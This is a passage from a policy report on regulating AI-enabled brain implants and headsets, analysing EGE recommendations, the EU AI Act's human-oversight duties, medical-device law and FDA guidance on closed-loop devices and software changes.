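The EGE wants to keep that approach. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations. The first is to strengthen the protection of brain data, and of the inferences drawn from them, under EU data protection law. The second is to support the responsible development of brain foundation models, general-purpose AI systems that learn from large collections of brain recordings and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The other three are to protect people against "disproportionate control"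 when others use their brain data in consequential settings, to build European public-interest capacity to govern these infrastructures, and to check whether existing EU rules are fit for purpose.

The phrase "disproportionate control" refers to control over people. The EGE wants to stop employers and insurers from gaining too much power through brain data. This goal is reasonable, but it differs from giving users control over their devices, and a law could achieve either one without the other.

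Much of this is arguably speculative, and the group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed. It asks for rules in proportion to both present abilities and plausible future ones. The breadth of the definition is a more practical difficulty. A regulator can test an implant or inspect a company's records, but it is hard to know where an inspection of "institutional arrangements" would start or end.

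### What the argument means for a single device

The infrastructure argument matters a great deal for some devices and very little for others.

If a company replaced the speech interface's decoder with a brain foundation model on a remote server, the user could still correct every sentence. But the company would decide when the model changed, his corrections might help train a product for other people, and a lost connection could leave him unable to speak. If a wrong sentence caused harm, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the cloud provider or the maker of the implant, and each might understand only its own part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's responsibility gap would be wider than it is in a small trial. However, a model that had learned from many brains might need less of the user's time for calibration. An inspector who looked only at the correction screen would miss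 all of these effects.

The right to stop gives the wearer of a consumer headset only limited protection. Taking off the headset ends the recording, but any model already trained on the wearer's data keeps working. Refusing to wear one doesn't fully protect people either. According to the UNESCO brochure, eye movements, heart-rate variability and skin conductance can also reveal something about mental states, so the Recommendation covers such data too. The EGE's first recommendation, as summarised, covers only brain data and inferences from them, so it might not protect someone whose employer monitors them through a smartwatch.

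An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease can work with almost no infrastructure of this kind. One that follows a simple rule set by a clinician needs no cloud service or shared model. In their summary form, none of the five recommendations covers how the clinician sets that rule or whether the patient can pause the adjustments. A government could adopt all five without changing the controls available to the patient.

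The infrastructure approach therefore works best as an addition to device rules. It covers decisions people make far from the patient, such as replacing a model, but it would be a poor substitute for giving the patient a way to respond when the treatment feels wrong.

### Oversight in proportion to autonomy and reversibility

Two months later, the EGE issued a joint statement on AI in general with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, dated 16 November 2026, argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". According to the abstract, lower-risk applications may move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

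DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary based on the abstract and the Commission's news page, uses the phrase "meaningful human oversight". The abstract uses only "human oversight" and gives no test for whether oversight is meaningful. The commentary's phrase falls awkwardly between human oversight and the stricter standard of meaningful human control.

The three criteria are more useful than the adjective. The abstract isn't about brain devices, but the criteria help to distinguish between them. An adaptive stimulator scores higher on autonomy than the speech interface, whose user starts and corrects its output. Both require brain surgery, which is difficult to reverse, but a sentence on a screen is easy to undo, so a regulator applying the criteria would need to assess the implant and its output separately.

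### Judging the use instead of the device

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Virginia Mahieu works, released *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* on 2 November 2026. The study covers brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that would give healthy people abilities beyond the normal human range. No BCI on the market has reliably done this in real-world conditions, according to Nexithon Technologies' account of the study, *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026).

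The researchers held nine structured interviews with scientists and company staff in Germany, the United States, Britain, Sweden and Spain. Participants in a Brussels workshop then worked through seven scenarios, including a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke and a classroom of students in EEG headbands. The experts expected healthy users to gain better control of external devices first, followed by speech decoding without surgery, but gave no dates. Nine interviews are thin evidence for a forecast, though they are enough to develop good scenarios.

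The study places uses of BCIs on a continuum from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation. The same headset can sit at different points depending on who wears it and why, so a rule that sorts products by type will keep misplacing it. The study proposes four questions about each use instead. Here they are for an EEG headband in two settings:

| Question | A paralysed woman types with it at home | An airline monitors a pilot's fatigue with it |
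|---|---|---|
| Which capability does it affect? | Her ability to communicate | The pilot's alertness, or at least the airline's knowledge of it |
| Who benefits? | She does | Passengers, the airline and perhaps the pilot |
| Who carries the risk? | She does, if it types the wrong word | The pilot, who could lose work over a false alarm |
| Is refusal genuinely possible? | Yes, but she may have no other way to communicate | Only if refusing doesn't harm the pilot's career |

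A technical inspection would find the same headband in both cases. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) similarly argues that laws governing data by its use can protect basic researchers without halting science.

Focusing on use also has a weakness, because some means of control have to be built into a device before anyone knows how people will use it. A pause button, a record of each adjustment or a way to work without an internet connection is hard to add after sale. Physical danger doesn't depend much on purpose either. Nexithon Technologies notes that the EU applies medical-device rules to all equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even when the maker claims no medical benefit. Basing the rule on the type of device is sensible, because the current has the same effect on a gamer's brain as on a patient's.

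The study's nine recommendations allow both approaches. They include regulating by use, but also promoting reversibility and holding someone accountable over a device's whole life, which makers have to plan for from the start. None of the four questions covers whether anyone can override the AI while it is running, so a regulator would have to add that.

It would also have to decide who answers the questions. The study singles out schools, workplaces and the armed forces as places where people depend on those above them, and there the institution buying the headbands would probably fill in the form. Its view of whether a pilot can refuse may differ from the pilot's. California's law avoids part of this problem. From 1 January 2027, Nexithon Technologies reports, employers there may not use AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, so in most cases no one has to establish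 whether a worker consented freely. But the law has exceptions for safety and for some federally regulated defence and aerospace work. Fatigue monitoring is a safety measure, so the ban may not cover the truck driver and the pilot.

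## The EU AI Act and medical-device law

Two European Union laws apply to AI-enabled brain implants and, unlike the charters and UNESCO's Recommendation, are binding. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) requires a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and works as intended before selling it. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds duties for AI systems that could do serious harm. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run.

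That duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed it to 2 August 2028, and a pending revision of the MDR may change it again before then.

Suppose a company wants to launch an implant for Parkinson's disease in 2029. Electrodes deep in the patient's brain record its activity and deliver current. Several times a second, a classifier trained on her own recordings estimates whether she needs more or less stimulation, and the implant adjusts the current within limits her neurologist has set. Researchers have already tried the principle in the four-patient study of trained classifiers.

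### From implant to high-risk AI system

The AI Act is relevant only if the implant contains an AI system. According to the legal scholar Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the Act defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system may keep learning after sale but doesn't have to. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

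The classifier qualifies as an AI system because it learned from recordings how to tell one brain state from another. A simpler implant, which raises the current whenever beta activity passes a level the neurologist chose, probably does not. The Act would then not cover the simpler implant, although its current reaches the brain just as fast and the patient has no better chance to intervene. If machine-learning software in the clinic suggests the level and the implant applies it as a fixed rule, the software is an AI system but the implant arguably isn't.

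The MDR covers all these implants because their manufacturers intend them for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease. It puts implants with a power source in class III, its highest risk class. A class III device needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for high-risk status. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must need third-party assessment. The MDR is in Annex I and the implant needs a notified body, so the main point open to argument is whether the AI system is a "safety component".

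The Digital Omnibus redefined "safety component". AI used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The classifier would still count even if its manufacturer described it as a way of optimising a treatment that already works, because a patient may fall if it mistakes her walking for sleep and cuts the current.

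A better argument for the manufacturer is that a failure endangers nobody if the neurologist's limits are so tight that even the worst mistake leaves the patient with a tolerable dose. Oddly, safer built-in limits would then strengthen the case for escaping the duty of oversight. The argument would probably fail for Parkinson's disease, where too little current can cause a fall even within a range that the patient tolerated in the clinic, but it might succeed for a milder condition.

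### What an overseer must be able to do

Once the implant is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the people assigned to oversight must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't specify who these people are. For the imagined implant, the work might divide like this:

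| Ability in Article 14(4) | Who could exercise it | When | What the design would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Neurologist or specialist nurse | Before surgery and at each review | Known error rates for each activity, and an alert when the signal deteriorates |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Neurologist | When software suggests new settings | The patient's symptom diary on screen before the suggestion |
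| (c) Interpret the output | Neurologist, with the company's engineers for odd cases | Hours to weeks after the event | A timed record of each change and of the state the classifier inferred |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Patient or carer; neurologist | Seconds to minutes; at the next review | A control that suspends the automatic adjustments |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Patient, carer or emergency doctor | Seconds to minutes | A tested setting for the implant to fall back on |

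The neurologist has time to study the classifier's error rates. The patient can't watch it work, but she knows how she feels, which no recording shows completely.

The meaning of "interpreting the output" is less obvious. Many AI systems produce a score or a recommendation, which a person reads before acting. Here the output is a current that has already entered the brain, and the neurologist needs to interpret why the system delivered it. Suppose the patient slows down every afternoon at four. The classifier may have wrongly classified her as resting, the sensor may have picked up electrical noise, or the current may already have reached its limit when her medication wore off. In the last case, the AI made no error and the limit needs changing. Without a record of what the classifier inferred from moment to moment, the neurologist would have to guess which of these happened.

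The provision on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, is the weakest of the five. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this bias, and a manufacturer might try to satisfy that with a warning in the manual. The provision particularly covers systems that give people information or recommendations, so it matters most in the clinic, when software proposes new limits and a busy neurologist accepts them. But patients can also rely too much on an implant. Someone who believes it is taking care of her symptoms may not mention that they have got worse.

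### Adjustments faster than a human reaction

An overseer must be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", but nobody can override or reverse an individual adjustment once it has reached the brain.

A strict reading would therefore rule out every fast closed loop that uses AI, but the rest of Article 14 supports a looser one. Oversight measures must aim to prevent or minimise risk, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 has no general rule that a person must approve each output. The provider may build measures into the product before sale, or specify measures for the deployer (the professional user) to carry out. The Act seems to allow a human on the loop, who supervises the pattern of adjustments.

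On this reading, the neurologist and the manufacturer exercise most of the control beforehand, through settings such as how quickly the current may change and what the implant does when the signal is poor. The patient can't cancel a single change, but she can stop the implant from adapting for a longer period, such as an afternoon.

The looser reading could excuse too much, because a manufacturer might call it proportionate to give patients no controls on the grounds that they couldn't act fast enough for the controls to be useful. But many harms of stimulation build up over hours or days. Mania like that of Müller and Rotter's patient lasts long enough for relatives or doctors to intervene, if the device lets them.

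The same difficulty arises earlier, during testing. The Omnibus extends the AI Act's scheme for real-world testing to AI in products such as medical devices. One condition in Article 60 of the 2024 Act is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. No stimulator could meet this condition if it were read literally. Regulators will have to decide whether restoring the patient's earlier settings is close enough to reversal. The MDR's rules on clinical investigations would apply in any case.

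### Stopping the AI without stopping the treatment

Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power usually does this for a robot arm, but it may not for a brain stimulator, because symptoms can return quickly, and sometimes dangerously, when the current stops.

The wording allows a solution because it requires only the AI system to halt, and in this implant the AI system is the classifier. The classifier could stop while the implant keeps delivering a steady current at a setting the neurologist has tested, which is conventional deep brain stimulation.

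Someone has to prepare the fallback, though. A setting that suited the patient two years ago may be too weak now, so the neurologist would need to retest it from time to time. Which fallback is safe also depends on the disease. If an epilepsy implant relied on a learned detector to stimulate only at the start of a seizure, halting the AI would end the treatment, so the manufacturer might have to supply a simple threshold to take over.

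Some patients will want to switch everything off anyway. Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free and informed consent in medicine. A good design would separate the off switch from the control that pauses the adjustments, so that a patient who only wants to pause them does not lose her treatment by accident. An emergency doctor who has never seen that model of device would need to be able to find both controls.

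### The patient who is not a deployer

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system "to the deployer" in a form that gives the overseers these abilities. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A patient's everyday use of an implant seems clearly to fall under this exception. The MDR's term "user" is broader and includes lay people as well as health professionals. According to the trade publisher GMP Publishing, official guidance clarifies the difference between the two terms.

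If the patient isn't the deployer, the hospital is the best candidate. Its neurologist chooses the settings, reviews the recordings and decides whether the adaptive mode stays on, so the hospital arguably uses the system under its authority even while the patient is at home. Article 26 then gives it several duties:

- Follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.
- Assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
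- Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

To suspend use across several hundred patients, a hospital would have to call them all in unless it could switch their implants to fixed settings remotely. But it could then also make the switch without asking the patients, and nothing in Article 26 requires their agreement.

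Article 26 does not reserve oversight for employees, so the hospital could perhaps assign it to the patient herself. She would then have to receive training and real authority over the device, which would strengthen her claim to an override. But she would also be responsible for supervising her own treatment even when asleep, exhausted or manic, and the hospital could blame her for whatever she missed. It would be better for the hospital to keep responsibility for oversight and give her the controls because she is the patient.

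The case is harder when a patient no longer has a clinic, for example because she has moved abroad or the hospital has ended its programme. If no professional uses the system, there is no deployer and Article 26 applies to nobody. The provider still has a basic duty, because Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system and does not mention deployers. But the provider meets most of that duty through design work done before sale, and a button is less useful when nobody is reviewing the recordings.

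The patient has few rights under the Act. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI-based decision, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, so she can't rely on it to learn why her stimulation current changed.

Article 26 comes fairly close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition because it requires a competent overseer with authority. It does not settle who is responsible for a bad outcome, however, since the hospital can point to the manufacturer's instructions and the manufacturer can point to the neurologist's limits.

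### What the manufacturer has to prove

A notified body will want evidence that oversight works. The AI Act's list of technical documents, in Annex IV, includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including those that help deployers to interpret its outputs. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 13 requires instructions that describe the oversight measures. For the imagined implant, useful evidence might include:

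- simulations showing that no classifier error can push the current past the neurologist's limits;
- a test of whether patients with a tremor can find and use the fallback control at home, when their symptoms are at their worst;
- a test of whether neurologists can work out from the log why a strange episode happened;
- clinical data on how patients fare after a sudden return to fixed settings.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the AI Board, which both consist mainly of member-state representatives, issued MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance on combining the two laws. The European Commission announced it on 19 June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025), more than a year before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary for device makers, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but this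 does not change their class under the MDR. Manufacturers can fit the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical file and post-market monitoring, as long as these fully cover both laws.

This should mean that a manufacturer doesn't have to write two files. It also suits neurotechnology, because a limit on the current is both a medical safety measure and an oversight measure.

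Harmonised standards would go further. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards for the AI Act are late, which the European Parliament and Council cite as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They also instruct the Commission to request further standards or similar documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

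Until suitable standards exist, manufacturers have to argue from the wording of Article 14, and two notified bodies might reach different views on how quickly an override must work. Manufacturers can use the international usability standard IEC 62366-1, under which they already test products with representative users. These tests can establish whether patients find the override button, but manufacturers need clinical evidence to establish whether pressing it leaves patients safe.

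Assessors may also be scarce. Under the Omnibus, notified bodies that already work under laws such as the MDR may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months without a designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin.

### When the duties start, and what may overtake them

The EU passed the Omnibus quickly so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July. Duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, which include medical devices. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the European Commission's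 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows.

Many implants will remain exempt for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully puts even one unit of a model on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A patient who receives an implant in 2032 could therefore get one that was not designed to meet Article 14. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant changes to old software, even changes that would give patients a better override.

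The Commission may also limit Article 14. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already protects people at least as well, and Article 14 is among the eligible provisions. The MDR requires devices that supply energy to deliver it accurately, and it has rules on safe use by lay people. But it has no general rule that a person must be able to override software, so it would be hard to call the two laws equivalent on this point.

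The revision of the MDR could have a larger effect. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR. They mostly do not apply to products covered by Section B, and the EU is supposed to write corresponding requirements into each of those product laws instead. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would change both the MDR and the Annex I list. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the plan as making the device rules the primary framework.

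MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that Parliament already tried to move the AI requirements into the product laws during the Omnibus negotiations, while the Council of member states wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel. The Council prevailed, and only machinery moved to Section B. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, regrets the outcome, arguing that the MDR is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds administrative work and may delay patients' access to new technology.

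The campaign group Health Action International had warned against the move in March. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that medical AI in Section B would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations, and that "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in the MDR would not close the gap.

The effect on human oversight depends on which articles lawmakers copy. Under the Omnibus, the laws in Section B are expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which would include Article 14 on human oversight. Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers, is outside that range. Unless the revised MDR adds a similar duty, the hospital would no longer have to assign them, and it would hardly matter whether the patient counted as a deployer.

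By early December 2026, Parliament's health committee had adopted its position on the revision, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members are paid to carry out such checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a final text, so a company designing an implant now can't be sure which law will govern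 its override button.

### Headsets and the banned practices

A headset that sends current through the skull falls under the MDR whatever its purpose, and the joint guidance covers it. If AI controls the current, the system will probably be high-risk under the AI Act.

A relaxation or gaming headset that only records brain activity usually isn't a medical device. Its AI becomes high-risk mainly through Annex III, for instance if it recognises emotions or evaluates employees. The duties for high-risk systems then start in December 2027. Someone who buys a headset for her own use isn't a deployer, and there is no hospital to act as deployer instead.

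Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whatever device it runs on. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A headset that nudges its wearer towards a cheap purchase would probably not cause enough harm to be banned.

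Elizalde Carranza finds that brain stimulation doesn't fit neatly under the AI Act's ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. A subliminal image reaches the brain through the eyes, even though the viewer doesn't notice it, whereas stimulation bypasses perception and acts on the neurons directly. Manipulation and deceit usually mean persuading or tricking someone, which a current doesn't do.

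Animal experiments show why the gap matters. Elizalde Carranza cites one in which researchers used ultrasound to steer monkeys' choices between two targets. In another, researchers trained mice to drink when they saw a certain image, then triggered the same pattern of brain activity directly, and the mice drank as if they had seen it. If a company did this to people, it would be strange if the ban did not apply just because the company had not shown them an image. A court would have some support for a broad reading, since the Act's preamble mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as a possible means of manipulation. But that passage concerns the stimuli that such interfaces present to people.

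The preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, so the ban is unlikely to affect a neurologist whose patient consented to stimulation. Elizalde Carranza notes that it is unclear whether the preamble also protects compulsory treatment.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even with consent, so it protects a pupil who would have felt unable to refuse. It covers only emotions. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the monitoring of tired pilots and drivers as an example. The ban therefore doesn't cover the truck driver's headband, and other law determines whether he can refuse to wear it. Elizalde Carranza also describes a headband from the company BrainCo that measures students' concentration and can report it to their teachers. Concentration isn't clearly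 an emotion, so a school might lawfully use that headband even though it couldn't use one that detected sadness. The AI would still be high-risk if the school used it to evaluate learning.

### Whether existing law is enough

Since 2017 some scientists and lawyers have called for "neurorights", new human rights that would protect the mind. Elizalde Carranza argues that these may be unnecessary because the AI Act regulates the AI that brain devices increasingly depend on. The Act does not regulate neurotechnology as such, but its rules on AI cover much of what those devices can do. He adds that the campaign has lost momentum. Several international bodies have seen no evident need for new rights, and the Neurorights Foundation, one of the main advocates, has removed its call for neurorights from its website.

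The argument is strongest for misuse by other people, such as an employer who reads emotions or a company that manipulates its customers. The Act has specific bans on such misuse, and few new human rights would come with penalties like its fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

EU law is weaker on whether users can control their own devices. The AI Act does not cover the simple threshold implant or most research done before a product reaches the market, which would probably include a trial like the one of the speech interface. A recording headset used at home may carry no oversight duties. Mahieu and colleagues want the EU to do more, and gaps like these support their position.

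Neurorights would not fill most of the gaps either. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity, but no manufacturer could learn from it that an implant needs a tested fallback setting. Patients would benefit more from a short rule in the MDR requiring any implant that adjusts stimulation automatically, with or without AI, to let the patient pause the adjustments and return to a fixed setting that her doctor has checked. Lawmakers are revising the MDR now. The extra cost would fall mainly on makers of threshold devices, who would face a duty that the AI Act doesn't impose on them. They could fairly reply that a return to fixed settings is easy to build but takes clinic time to keep safe.

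## The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for implants, closed loops and changing software

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act. To sell a brain implant there, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA's guidance on brain devices doesn't list human oversight as a separate duty. Makers have to work out what could go wrong when people use the device, test whether those people can handle those problems, and keep later software changes within agreed limits.

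The FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices. Its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* describes a system that puts every device in one of three risk classes, which determine its route to market. Deep brain stimulators are in class III, the highest, and need the most demanding approval. Before testing an unapproved implant on people, researchers normally need an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission for the trial.

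The guidance documents aren't binding. The word "should" in them indicates a recommendation, and a company may choose another method that satisfies the law. But the FDA also decides whether the device can go on sale, so a company that doesn't follow the advice needs a convincing alternative.

### Testing an implant in the laboratory and at home

In May 2021 the FDA published guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. The FDA called it a "leapfrog" guidance, its term for early thinking about a technology still in development. The guidance applies to implants that restore lost movement or sensation, including those that operate a computer or a communication device, so it fits Card and colleagues' speech interface fairly well. It does not cover headsets, and it appears not to cover stimulators for Parkinson's disease.

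The maker starts with a risk analysis, a table of everything that could plausibly go wrong, with the causes, the remedy for each and the reasons the remaining risk is acceptable. No single failed component should create an unacceptable risk. For example, the wireless link might drop while a paralysed woman is using a robotic arm to lift a cup of hot tea. If the arm repeats the last command, it may pour the tea over her, whereas if it stops and holds its position, she can wait for help. For software that controls a wheelchair or an artificial limb, the FDA also wants the analysis to cover hazards that arise when the algorithm changes.

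Some hazards occur even when every part works as designed. For example, a user may think she has paused the cursor, look at the wrong part of the screen and send a half-finished message. The FDA calls these use-related hazards and notes that their effects range from annoyance to death. It recommends looking for them through satisfaction surveys, simulated use and "cognitive walk-throughs", in which evaluators ask what a user would understand at each step of a task.

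A company usually doesn't need to complete this validation before an early feasibility study, a small trial in which a device often goes into people for the first time. The first participants may therefore rely on controls that aren't fully validated. The FDA reasons that researchers can find and fix problems during the study, which is sensible as long as the researchers stay close by.

The FDA wants trials to include realistic use at home. It recommends following participants for at least a year, because electrodes can lose their signal over time. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it also addresses carers, and recommends assessing their safety and whether they have the time, attention and physical ability to start the system, maintain it and call a doctor.

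One suggested condition for joining a trial is that participants can communicate by speaking or by typing on a computer. This gives them a way to say "stop" that may not depend on the implant, but it would exclude some of the people who most need a speech interface. Companies can propose different criteria if they justify them clinically, but they would then need another reliable signal of refusal, such as an agreed eye movement.

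The other condition is that the patient has a carer who is willing and able to check every day for changes in behaviour and problems with the surgical wound. These checks might catch a case like Müller and Rotter's manic patient, who had no reason to complain himself.

The guidance also covers systems assembled from several companies' products. For example, one company might make the electrodes, another the decoder and a third the robotic arm. The FDA intends to evaluate the system as a whole. If testing the whole system isn't feasible, it wants an explanation of how the maker would trace a malfunction to the component that caused it. This tracing is useful, but it wouldn't satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because investigators could prove that the decoder failed while all three companies denied blame.

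### Closed loops and the person who takes over

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. The guidance grew out of a 2015 workshop on critical care, and most of its examples are hospital devices, such as ventilators and anaesthesia machines, where a nurse or doctor is usually nearby. The FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but that these raise further issues, such as long-term use.

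Neither document fully covers an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease. The BCI guidance covers brain implants but apparently not those for Parkinson's, and the closed-loop guidance covers automatic adjustment but only partly covers implants. The FDA still approved such a stimulator in 2025, because approval depends on evidence about the particular device.

The closed-loop guidance has a clear advantage over the AI Act because it applies whether or not the device contains AI. An implant that uses a simple threshold is a closed loop, just like one that uses a trained classifier. The guidance offers much less on machine learning itself. Makers should describe the model, its training and its test data, and explain how well the data represent the intended patients. For anything more specific, the FDA invites them to discuss their plans with its staff.

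Much of the engineering detail comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The FDA recommends that makers follow this standard or an equivalent method. The standard's performance measures include how quickly a controller responds, how far it overshoots the target, how long it takes to settle and how far from the target it ends up.

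Suppose a stimulator's target is a beta activity of 10, in arbitrary units, and a disturbance pushes the activity up to 16. The implant increases the current and the activity falls to 7, an overshoot of 3 units. After 40 seconds the activity stays between 9 and 11, so if the maker has defined that range as close enough, the settling time is 40 seconds. If the activity settles at 10.5, the steady-state deviation is 0.5.

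These figures measure how well the implant reaches its target, not whether 10 is a good target for this patient. A controller could score perfectly on all of them while keeping someone manic. The FDA asks makers to say whether the device chooses the target itself and to consider whether patients will be able to change it, but it doesn't recommend one answer over the other.

The agency's recommendations on safety features go into more detail about what people need. Applied to the imagined Parkinson's implant from the discussion of the AI Act, they might look like this:

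| Feature | What the FDA recommends considering | On the Parkinson's implant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Limits on the amount of energy, the total over time and the rate of change | A minimum and maximum current, and a limit on the size of each step |
| Fallback mode | A safe response to faults that doesn't obstruct a person taking over | A steady current at a setting the neurologist has tested |
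| Alarm | A tested warning of hazardous situations | A vibration and message on the patient's handheld controller |
| Handover | The reason for the change, the treatment so far and how to respond | "Sensor fault: fixed setting in use. Call your clinic." |
| Log | Mode changes, adjustments and what people did | A timed record for the neurologist |

Handover requires giving the clinician enough information to take over, as well as an alarm. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump can continue at a predetermined rate while it alerts the clinician, who needs to know how much drug the patient has received, how her vital signs have changed, why the automatic mode ended and how to fix the problem. Before the automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt the clinician to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Similarly, a stimulator can record its own current,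 but it has no record of an extra tablet the patient took unless somebody enters it.

A closed loop that works well can also hide a patient's deterioration. If a machine keeps her blood pressure steady by giving her more and more of a drug, the blood-pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends showing how much treatment the device is delivering and warning people when it approaches its limits. In a Parkinson's patient, a slow rise in current over several months could mean that the disease is progressing or that an electrode is failing. A warning before the current reaches its maximum would give the neurologist time to find the cause.

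People change too when a machine takes over a task. Besides automation bias, the FDA names three risks:

- **Complacency:** users monitor the device less often or less carefully because they don't expect errors.
- **Loss of situational awareness:** they no longer know the state of the patient or the device.
- **Skill degradation:** they get worse at decisions that the device usually makes for them.

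If implants adjust themselves for years, fewer neurologists will regularly practice choosing fixed settings, and this loss of skill could undermine the fallback mode when the loop fails. The FDA suggests that training should use simulation to let people experience complacency, misplaced trust and failed alarms. This is a more practical answer to automation bias than the AI Act's.

The FDA's most demanding recommendation applies when the instructions make the user responsible for recognising a dangerous situation and intervening. The maker should then provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Designers should consider how long the user needs to react and whether she can reach the right control. For example, if the manual of an implant for people with severe tremor tells them to press a button when they feel unwell, the company should test whether they can press it. The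 FDA adds that a simulated test may not be enough, because some errors appear only in ordinary use.

### Changing the software after approval

A change to an approved implant that affects its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. For software that keeps learning, this would mean either constant applications or a decoder that gets steadily worse as the brain signals drift. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

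The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices with AI. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025, eight months after the previous one. The process works like this:

1. The company describes the changes it plans to make. They have to be specific enough to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use.
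2. It sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change. This covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way the update reaches users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. The company makes a change and tests it under the protocol. If the new version misses a pass mark, the company records the failure and doesn't release it.
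6. If the new version passes, the company releases it and updates the information for users.

The law allows the FDA to require labelling that people need as the device changes, and notification if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan. The agency recommends telling users from the start that the device has such a plan and that updates may affect its performance, and later explaining what has changed. The European Charter's signatories promise to obtain explicit agreement to each update, whereas an American company could follow its plan and, without asking, install new software in someone who would have preferred the old version.

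### A decoder that learns every month

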